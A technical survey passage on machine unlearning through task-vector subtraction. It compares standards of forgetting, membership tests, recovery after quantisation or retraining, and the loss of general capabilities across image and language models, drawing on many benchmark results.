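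Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this damage on the same images involved in the request. It contains portraits of 1,000 invented people, with questions about both private details, such as salary, and visible ones, such as appearance. Two existing methods made models forget the private details but also weakened their general understanding of images.

Their own method trains the model to answer "I don't know" about the private details and records the change in weights. It also records the change from training on a few examples to be kept, then removes elements of the first change that conflict with the second, such as those with opposite signs. A method that subtracts the forget vector should instead drop elements whose signs agree. For example, if a weight's element is 0.30 in the forget vector and 0.20 in the retain vector, subtracting the first undoes part of the second.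 This version would require only one extra fine-tune, on a small retain set, and could be applied separately to the encoder, connector and language model.

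## What counts as forgotten, and whether it comes back

Benchmarks such as MLLMU-Bench count a wrong answer as successful forgetting, but someone who asked for their data to be erased might expect more. An edited model could meet any of four standards, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. It answers questions about the forget set wrongly.
2. It scores the same as a retrained model, on the forget set and on everything else.
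3. Membership tests, which try to detect whether a model trained on particular data, find no trace of the forget set.
4. Nobody can cheaply recover the knowledge.

The right standard for forgetting depends on the purpose of unlearning. Ren and colleagues distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it, which leaves the knowledge in the model but keeps it out of the answers. They suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. They class task arithmetic among the methods intended to remove knowledge, but cite growing evidence that many such methods only suppress it.

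### When zero accuracy is the wrong target

Suppose a classifier has ten classes with 1,000 training images each, and gets 94% of new images right. If a removal request covers all 1,000 horse images, a model retrained without them never learns the label "horse", so its accuracy on horses is 0%. An edited model matches it on this measure if it also gets every horse wrong.

If the request covers 1,000 images drawn at random, the retrained model still trains on about 900 images of every class. It will classify about 940 of the forgotten images correctly, as it would 1,000 new images. An edited model that gets none of the forgotten images right is far from matching the retrained model, and does worse than guessing, which would get about 100 right.

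Zero accuracy would also reveal which images were forgotten. If someone mixes 1,000 forgotten images with 1,000 new ones, the edited model gets all the forgotten images wrong but only about 60 of the new ones, so about 94% of its wrong answers are on forgotten images. For randomly chosen images, the first standard therefore conflicts with the second and third.

### Membership tests on classifiers

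A model usually makes smaller errors on its training examples than on new ones. The simplest membership test classifies an example as training data if the model's error on it is below some threshold. Unlearning can fail this kind of test if the error stays too low or becomes abnormally high, as in the example above.

NegMerge provides the best evidence that a task-vector method has met the third standard. Its privacy score on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 almost equalled the retrained model's. But that is one average score on an easy dataset, and the edited model was still slightly too accurate on the forgotten images, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

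### Recovering a class from frozen features

An edit can stop a classifier from naming a class while leaving the features that identify it intact. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri tested for this in *Source-Free Class Relearning* (September 2026) by freezing the feature extractor and training a new linear classifier on its output. The table shows their results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on Tiny ImageNet, averaged over ten classes that they removed one at a time.

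| | Accuracy on the forgotten class | With a new linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0% | 84.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 80.4% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0% | 79.2% |
| Random labels | 0% | 89.0% |

The original model scored 88.0% on these classes, so the new classifier regained most or all of the lost accuracy, but it did so with the retrained model too. Features learned from the other 199 classes are evidently good enough to recognise one more, given labelled examples. Pre-training may also have helped. The transformer's high accuracy suggests it was pre-trained on a larger collection, and if that was ImageNet, the "retrained" model had already been trained on the forgotten classes.

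Recovery is therefore evidence of incomplete forgetting only if it exceeds the recovery seen in a retrained model. Dehghani and colleagues make this comparison with a second test, which adjusts the final layer without real images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the test raised the retrained model's average accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 33%. For DELETE and Bad Teacher, two methods that train the network to imitate altered outputs, it raised accuracy from about 0–1% to 95–96%, so those networks had kept information about the class that the retrained model never had. Habbati and colleagues found a similar gap in the features of networks trained on random labels.

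*Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) sets the stricter goal of making the class unrecognisable in the model's features. Its method, ERASE, keeps accuracy on forgotten classes near zero, even with new classifiers that recover those classes from the retrained model. In one example, the training shapes closest to a piano in the retrained model's features are all pianos, while none are in ERASE's features. This is over-forgetting by the second standard, but it could be what a developer wants before releasing a feature extractor.

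None of the ten methods that Dehghani and colleagues tested subtracts a task vector. Subtraction can't hide a class in CLIP by changing only the final layer, because the class vectors stay fixed. But the features may still separate the classes, as the below-chance scores on handwritten digits suggest. A new linear classifier would probably recover much of the lost ability. Testing this would take little compute, both on CLIP and on the CIFAR-10 classifiers from which Kim and colleagues removed a whole class.

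### Language models compared with retrained ones

TOFU's forget quality tests the second standard on the forget set. Converted back from logarithms, the scores that Cai and colleagues report give these p-values, where a value below 0.05 means that the test can tell the edited and retrained models apart:

| Share of TOFU to forget | Plain subtraction, 1B | Plain subtraction, 3B | Per-parameter, 1B | Per-parameter, 3B |
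|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 5% | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 10% | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The per-parameter columns use the gradient formula. Even plain subtraction passes when the request is to forget two authors, but that task has only 40 questions, too few to detect moderate differences. Both methods also fail the other half of the standard, because they erase much of what the model learned about the authors it should keep.

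MUSE tests the third standard. Lee and colleagues compare the forget set with holdout text, which is similar material that the model never trained on. Their membership test looks at the least predictable tokens in each passage, because even these tend to be fairly predictable in text the model has memorised. Let $A$ be the probability that a random forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a random holdout passage. If the model treats both sets alike, $A$ is about 0.5. The privacy-leakage score compares $A$ for the edited model with $A$ for the retrained one:

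$$100 \times \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A negative score means the forget set still looks too familiar, and a positive score means it looks suspiciously unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and 5.

| | Privacy leakage, news | Privacy leakage, books |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | −99.8 | −57.5 |
| Task-vector subtraction | −99.8 | −57.5 |
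| Who's Harry Potter | 109.6 | 56.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | −25.0 |

Subtraction did not change either score. On news, the retrained model's $A$ is 0.47, so a score of −99.8 means the edited model's $A$ is about 0.001, and the test can almost perfectly identify the articles that were supposed to be forgotten. This is expected because the edited model could still recite the text, but for the same reason we can infer little from this result about a subtraction that does remove the text.

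The other two methods show that meeting one standard guarantees little about meeting another. Who's Harry Potter brought verbatim recall of the news articles close to the retrained model's level, yet its leakage score implies an $A$ of about 0.99. The method made the articles look so unfamiliar that the test could identify them almost as reliably as before unlearning. Gradient ascent came close to passing on news, but only after the model had lost all measured knowledge of the retain set.

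Per-parameter arithmetic would be the most informative method for this test. It also matched the retrained model's verbatim recall on news, but Cai and colleagues do not report its privacy leakage.

### Storing the model at lower precision

Developers often store a finished language model with 8 or 4 bits per weight to save memory, a step called quantisation. It is much coarser than the 16-bit rounding that can affect fine-tuning. With $N$ bits, a simple scheme rounds each weight in a block to the nearest multiple of

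$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, the step $\Delta$ is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight in that block from 0.0220 to 0.0215, rounding erases the change at 4 bits, where both values become 0.02, but not at 8 bits, where they round to different values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. Across methods that also protect retained knowledge, models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. These are verbatim recall scores on the MUSE books:

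| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retain outputs held close to the original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

The retrained model's recall fell only slightly at 4 bits, from 14.3 to 13.6. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to small learning rates and extra loss terms, which keep the edited weights so close to the original ones that both round to nearly the same values.

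That explanation is probably incomplete. When the rounding step is 0.01, a change of 0.0005 has about a 5% chance of pushing a weight across a rounding boundary, but a weight that crosses moves by the whole step, 20 times the original change. The average change therefore stays the same, and in a wide layer much of the edit should survive, for the same reason that DARE can delete most of a task vector. Rounding also shifts the other weights by up to 0.005, ten times the size of the edit, which may undo the forgetting. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) supports this second explanation. It finds that standard unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of low forget loss, and that unlearning with a method that widens this region survives 4-bit quantisation.

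Rounding is probably less likely to undo subtraction than gradient-based unlearning when the vector starts from the base model. Cai and colleagues trained their vectors for longer than the gradient-based methods on TOFU, and at a higher learning rate on MUSE. Plain subtraction also doesn't constrain the edited weights to stay close to the full model's. But a small $\lambda$ or per-weight multipliers shrink the edit, and a vector that starts from the full model may already be very short. A larger edit is more likely to survive rounding, but it also does more damage.

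Cai and colleagues tested quantisation once, on the 1B Llama after per-parameter arithmetic with the gradient formula. Averaged over the three TOFU tasks, forget-set extraction rose from 0.072 to 0.095, still below the 0.726 measured before unlearning. Retain-set extraction also rose, from 0.376 to 0.421, which is consistent with rounding partly undoing the edit. Forget quality worsened from −0.69 to −1.34.

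This is encouraging, but the paper does not state the number of bits, and at 8 bits unlearning with gradient-based methods also survived quantisation. The paper concludes that its method still beats the others after quantisation, but its table gives the other methods' scores without quantisation. It does not test plain subtraction.

A developer could estimate the risk before storing the model by measuring the share of edited weights whose rounded value changes, as *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) does. This calculation works for a task vector at any $\lambda$ without further training. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes low-rank adapters as a remedy. Another proposed remedy is a higher learning rate applied only to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this kept 4-bit recall of the books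 at 16.4 in one case where it had otherwise returned to 75.6, though it made the results sensitive to the settings.

### Recovery by further training

Further training can also bring back forgotten knowledge. Dehghani and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning restored knowledge to language models, and one in which training an image classifier only on retained images reversed the removal of individual examples. None of the subtraction experiments in this report include such a test. This is of some concern because training on material similar to the forget set would tend to move the weights back along the task vector.

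Anyone who has the task vector can also restore the original model exactly by adding $\lambda\tau$ back. The copy fine-tuned on the forget set is another risk, because it has learned the data that someone asked to remove. A developer who has to erase personal data would need to delete both, which is hard to do with methods such as CATA that keep every vector for later requests.

### Which standards subtraction has met

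| | Wrong answers | Scores like a retrained model | Membership tests | Resistance to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Met for many datasets | No retrained model to compare with | Not tried | Not tried |
| Image classifiers | Met for whole classes | Nearly met for whole classes (Unmerge) and on easy random images (NegMerge) | Met once, by NegMerge on CIFAR-10 | Not tried |
| Language models | Met on TOFU, but not in the original MUSE test | Met on some TOFU forget sets, but not on retained knowledge | Failed on MUSE, by an edit that had not removed the text | One quantisation test, of per-parameter arithmetic |
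| Generative vision-language models | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

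## General capabilities after unlearning

An edited model can pass every test of forgetting and still have lost the ability to write code or follow an instruction. There are three circles of knowledge around a forget set that an edit can damage:

1. Close neighbours of the forget set, such as a person's profession when the request covers only their address.
2. Other fine-tuned knowledge, which the model learned in the same round of training, such as the TOFU authors it should still know.
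3. General capabilities, which come mostly from pre-training, such as grammar, arithmetic and world knowledge.

The usual measures each cover only part of this.

| Measure | Close neighbours | Other fine-tuned knowledge | General capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | Only where its classes resemble the target | Does not apply to CLIP | Classifying everyday images |
| Perplexity on encyclopedia text | No | No | Predicting one kind of prose |
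| TOFU's model utility | No | Other invented authors, a third of the score | Real authors and world facts, two thirds |
| MUSE's retain score | Books: fan-wiki articles about the same novels | News: other BBC articles | No |

Another weakness of ImageNet accuracy is that researchers use it to choose λ, under the 95% rule. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of MUSE, the benchmark measures utility only by knowledge of the retain set, so a model could lose the ability to add without lowering its utility score.

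TOFU's utility score covers the retain set as well as real authors and world facts, but it can hide a loss because it is a harmonic mean of nine scores, which depends mostly on the lowest ones. Suppose the six scores on real authors and world facts are all 0.50, and the three on the retain set are all 0.95. The harmonic mean is 0.59. If the retain-set scores then fall to 0.49, the mean falls only to 0.50. These nine scores are invented, but the two means are close to the 0.599 and 0.495 that Cai and colleagues report for the 1B Llama before and after plain subtraction.

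### What subtraction did to general capabilities

The table collects results from the language-model experiments discussed so far. It does not cover all published results, and its TOFU scores also reflect some knowledge learned in fine-tuning. The last column shows whether the edit removed its target, because a high score does not count as success if the edit removed nothing.

| Source | Model | Target | General test | Before and after | Did forgetting succeed? |
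|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | Toxic language | Perplexity, encyclopedia text | 16.4 to 16.9 | Yes |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, LoRA | Toxic language | Perplexity, encyclopedia text | 16.44 to 16.67 | Yes |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Alpaca-LoRA | Toxic replies | Helpfulness, rated by GPT-4 | 7.87 to 7.63 | Mostly |
| Liu, Dou and colleagues | OPT 2.7B | Harmful answers | Perplexity, ordinary questions | 31.5 to 37.6 | Partly |
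| Liu, Dou and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Harmful answers | Perplexity, ordinary questions | 19.8 to 72.2 | Only slightly |
| Liu, Dou and colleagues | Llama-2 13B | Harmful answers | Perplexity, ordinary questions | 19.5 to 26.4 | Only slightly |
| Perin and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | Three traits, separately | GSM8K mathematics | 77.1 to 75.6–76.7 | Mostly |
| Perin and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 7B | Three traits, separately | GSM8K mathematics | 78.5 to 76.7–79.8 | Mostly |
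| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | Phi-1.5 | 4 TOFU authors | Utility, with one added test | 0.524 to 0.483 | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3.2 1B | 2 to 20 TOFU authors | TOFU utility | 0.599 to 0.495 | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B | 2 to 20 TOFU authors | TOFU utility | 0.666 to 0.612 | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B, Unmerge | 20 TOFU authors | TOFU utility | 0.666 to 0.630 | Yes |
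| *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* | Llama-3.1 8B | 6 books in turn | MMLU, general knowledge | 66.2 to 31.2 | Only slightly |
| *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* | Llama-3.1 8B | 6 books in turn | MT-Bench, conversation | 8.18 to 8.12 | Only slightly |
| *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* | Mistral 7B | 4 books in turn | MMLU, general knowledge | 60.7 to 55.8 | Partly |

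The GSM8K results are the best evidence that subtraction can leave a demanding skill intact. The test has 1,319 problems, so the difference between two scores near 77% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The six changes in score range from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.3, which is what chance alone would produce. However, Damirchi and colleagues found that subtracting a whole toxicity vector lowered performance on general knowledge and reasoning.

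On TOFU, Cai and colleagues found that plain subtraction damaged knowledge of real authors and world facts much less than knowledge of the retained invented authors. One plausible reason is that the task vector comes from question-answer pairs about invented authors, so it overlaps most with what the model learned from similar pairs. Most real authors and world facts also appeared many times in pre-training, in many phrasings, so a modest change to the weights is less likely to erase them. However, this result comes from short factual questions, so it doesn't show that reasoning or coding survived.

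A stronger edit can damage much more than the neighbouring facts. On the MUSE news task, plain subtraction made the model output gibberish. Cai and colleagues give the example of a question about the half-life of a plutonium isotope. The full model answered "24,000 years", while the edited model produced a few digits and broken phrases. The question is in the retain set, but the answer is ordinary physics, and a model with intact language skills would at least have written a sentence. An automatic gibberish detector's score for coherent answers fell from 0.800 to 0.685, which reflects only part of the damage.

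### Removing books one at a time

*Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* reports general capabilities after each of a series of removals. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B for one epoch on ten books from Project Gutenberg, then removed the books one at a time. At each step, they fine-tuned the current model on one book with a low-rank adapter and subtracted the whole resulting change in weights.

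The Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU) paper tests the model on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, and on MT-Bench, where another language model rates its conversation out of 10. To measure forgetting, the paper gives the model 100 tokens of a book and scores the overlap between its continuation and the original from 0 to 1. The table also includes the paper's own method, SSU, which restricts the weights that can change.

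| Books removed | Overlap with latest book, before unlearning | After subtraction | MMLU, subtraction | MT-Bench, subtraction | MMLU, SSU | MT-Bench, SSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 66.2 | 8.18 | 66.2 | 8.18 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 66.2 | 8.20 | 66.3 | 8.23 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.167 | 58.5 | 8.08 | 65.2 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.147 | 53.2 | 8.12 | 64.8 | 8.39 |
| 4 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 49.8 | 8.15 | 64.3 | 8.25 |
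| 5 | 0.149 | 0.136 | 48.9 | 8.19 | 64.3 | 8.14 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 31.2 | 8.12 | 63.0 | 8.24 |
| 7 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 34.8 | 7.89 | 62.9 | 8.14 |
| 8 | 0.167 | 0.151 | 35.2 | 7.93 | 62.6 | 8.23 |
| 9 | 0.163 | 0.000 | 0 | 4.24 | 60.5 | 8.12 |
| 10 | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0 | 3.92 | 60.2 | 8.02 |

The first removal did no measurable harm. After six, the model's MMLU score had fallen by more than half, but its conversation rating had hardly changed. A developer who tested only conversation would have noticed little until the ninth removal, when the model stopped working altogether.

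There was also very little memorized text to remove. Before unlearning, the overlap for the first book was 0.153, compared with 0.138 for books outside the fine-tuning data, so one epoch of fine-tuning had not taught the model to recite it. Unlearning therefore lowered MMLU scores while causing very little forgetting.

A model can also score well on either general test and poorly on the other, so neither test can replace the other. After gradient ascent with retain training had removed five books, MMLU was still 64.0 but MT-Bench had fallen to 4.94. After eight books, gradient ascent alone left MMLU at 26.7, close to guessing, but MT-Bench at 7.72.

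The fall in MMLU scores may not reflect lost knowledge. A model that knows nothing should still get about 25% by guessing. The score ended at zero with plain subtraction and fell to 20.0% after nine books with gradient ascent, so the models must sometimes have failed to give a valid answer. In this version of MMLU, the model sees five solved examples and has to answer in the same form. The task vector came from training the model to continue passages of text, and subtracting it may have weakened the model's ability to continue a pattern. The paper does not report how many answers were invalid. If many were, the model may have kept more knowledge than its score suggests, though it would still have lost a useful ability.

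Cutting the learning rate to a tenth from the sixth book onwards did not prevent the damage, and that book brought the largest fall in MMLU before the final collapse. Low-rank adapters, which seemed to do little harm when the target was toxicity, did not prevent it either. Restricting which weights could change helped, since SSU declined faster without that restriction.

Mistral 7B failed sooner. Its MMLU score fell from 60.7 to 55.8 after four books and to zero after five. This time the conversation rating also declined before the collapse, from 7.46 to 6.49, and then fell to 1.0.

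### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Retention scores are misleading on their own. In the original MUSE test, subtraction preserved knowledge of the retained news articles but removed almost nothing, and an unmodified model would have scored about as well on retention. The same problem affects comparisons between other methods. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing methods and its own, Selective Unlearning, on MUSE news. Selective Unlearning applies the forgetting loss only around tokens that carry information specific to the forget set. The existing methods reduced retained knowledge from 0.55 to between 0.00 and 0.30. The one that kept 0.30 also left verbatim recall of the forget set at 0.35, the highest of the six.

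Wan and colleagues conclude that Selective Unlearning preserves retained knowledge better than the existing methods. Its better version kept 0.20, which is *less* than three of them kept. But those three left verbatim recall at 0.17 or more, whereas Selective Unlearning lowered it to 0.02. Gradient ascent with retain training also reached 0.02, and it kept 0.17 of the retained knowledge. Among methods that forgot as much, Selective Unlearning therefore does have an advantage, but a small one. (These scores cover only the news articles, so they don't show how much general knowledge the models lost.)

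A fair comparison fixes the amount of forgetting, adjusts each method's strength until it reaches that amount, and only then looks at what survives. This is easy with subtraction, because trying another λ requires only arithmetic and a new evaluation. The results that Cai and colleagues report for the 1B Llama on the 5% TOFU task happen to include an exact match:

| | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set | Model utility |
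|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.727 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Retrained model | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.599 |
| Subtraction, λ = 1 | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.478 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.090 | 0.171 | 0.457 |
| Subtraction, λ = 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.396 | 0.560 |

At λ = 1, subtraction looks about as harmful as gradient ascent with retain training, keeping slightly less of the retain set and slightly more utility. But subtraction also forgets more, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. At λ = 0.5, both methods leave forget-set extraction at 0.090, and subtraction keeps more than twice as much of the retain set and 0.10 more utility. It also does better on forget quality, the other measure of forgetting, at −1.3 against −8.8.

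The 10% task gives a similar result. The halved vector left forget-set extraction at 0.082 and kept a utility of 0.548, while gradient ascent with retain training left extraction at 0.076 and kept a utility of 0.434. No fair comparison is possible on the 1% task because the halved vector forgot more than any training-based method. Each training-based method ran with only one group of settings, so a search over settings might narrow the gap.

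In the book experiment, SSU retained more general capability than plain subtraction and forgot at least as much. After Llama had unlearned four books, its overlap with the latest book was 0.144 with SSU and 0.150 with subtraction, and its overlap with the three earlier books was 0.152 with both. Its MMLU score was 64.3 with SSU and 49.8 with subtraction. The two methods can therefore be ranked without adjusting for differences in forgetting.

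On Mistral, most of the apparent forgetting from subtraction was a loss of the ability to continue any book. After four books, overlap with the latest book had fallen by 0.039 with subtraction and 0.017 with SSU, but overlap with books the model was not asked to forget had also fallen, by 0.030 and 0.005 respectively. Excluding this general decline, the drop was 0.010 for subtraction and 0.012 for SSU. At this roughly equal level of specific forgetting, SSU kept an MMLU score of 60.0, compared with 55.8 for subtraction.

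### An example of broader testing

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tested a much wider range of abilities than the subtraction experiments did. Their method, CLReg, adds a training term that pushes the model's internal features for the forget set away from those for the retain set. They combined it with SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, to remove TOFU authors from the 3B Llama. They then compared SimNPO with and without CLReg on 13 scores from eight benchmarks. These are nine of the scores:

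| Benchmark | Ability | SimNPO | With CLReg | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.590 | 0.593 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.644 | 0.654 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 0.451 | 0.415 | 0.7 |
| MBPP | Writing code | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 0.433 | 0.448 | 0.7 |
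| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.9 |
| IFEval, strict | Following instructions | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.1 |
| IFEval, loose | Following instructions | 0.575 | 0.555 | 0.7 |

Eight of the 13 scores rose, but where standard errors were reported, no difference exceeded about 1.1 of them. Tang and Khanna therefore describe the model's capabilities as preserved rather than improved.

The standard errors also show how much damage each benchmark could miss. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference between two models that each solve 45% of them has a standard error of

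$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55}{164}} \approx 0.055$$

The model's HumanEval score would need to fall by about 0.11, a quarter of its value, to exceed two standard errors, so an edit that leaves the score "unchanged" may have done considerable harm to coding. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, a fall of 0.012 would be enough. Comparing the original and edited models problem by problem would detect smaller changes on either test.

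Both models in this comparison had undergone unlearning. The results suggest that CLReg adds little or no harm, but they don't show how much harm SimNPO itself did. A similar study of subtraction would need scores for the full model as well, and preferably for a retrained one.

The model with CLReg produced much less coherent text on questions about the forgotten authors. A detector's average coherence score fell from 0.868 to 0.585. The 13 general benchmark scores may not reflect this change because none of the benchmarks includes questions about those authors.

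Tang and Khanna do report general knowledge before and after unlearning in another experiment, on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in Zephyr-7B. MMLU fell from 0.581 to between 0.486 and 0.572, depending on the method. Two methods kept MMLU at about 0.57 but removed very different amounts of hazardous knowledge. RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction, lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 0.440 to 0.282, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. PDU, which treats unlearning as constrained optimisation, lowered it only to 0.366.

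### Abilities that the subtraction experiments did not test

None of the subtraction experiments above reports a score for writing code. Several other abilities are also missing, and the existing tests are poor guides to them:

- **Long reasoning.** GSM8K problems take only a few steps. Small errors compound over many steps, as in the robot tasks, so an edit that barely changes a GSM8K score could still ruin a 200-step solution, unless the model notices and corrects its errors.
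- **Tool use.** A model that calls a search engine or runs a program has to write its request in an exact format. The MMLU scores of zero after nine books suggest that an edited model may fail at this kind of precision, and conversation ratings did not reveal the earlier decline.
- **Long documents and other languages.** The tests above use mostly short English questions, so they would miss a loss that appears only after many pages or only in another language.
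- **Safety training.** Fine-tuning a chat model on a novel may weaken its habit of refusing dangerous requests. The task vector would then include that change, and subtracting it might make the model refuse too often. A vector that contains some of the refusal habit would have the opposite effect.

Safety training needs two tests, one with harmful requests and one with harmless requests that resemble them, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first test.
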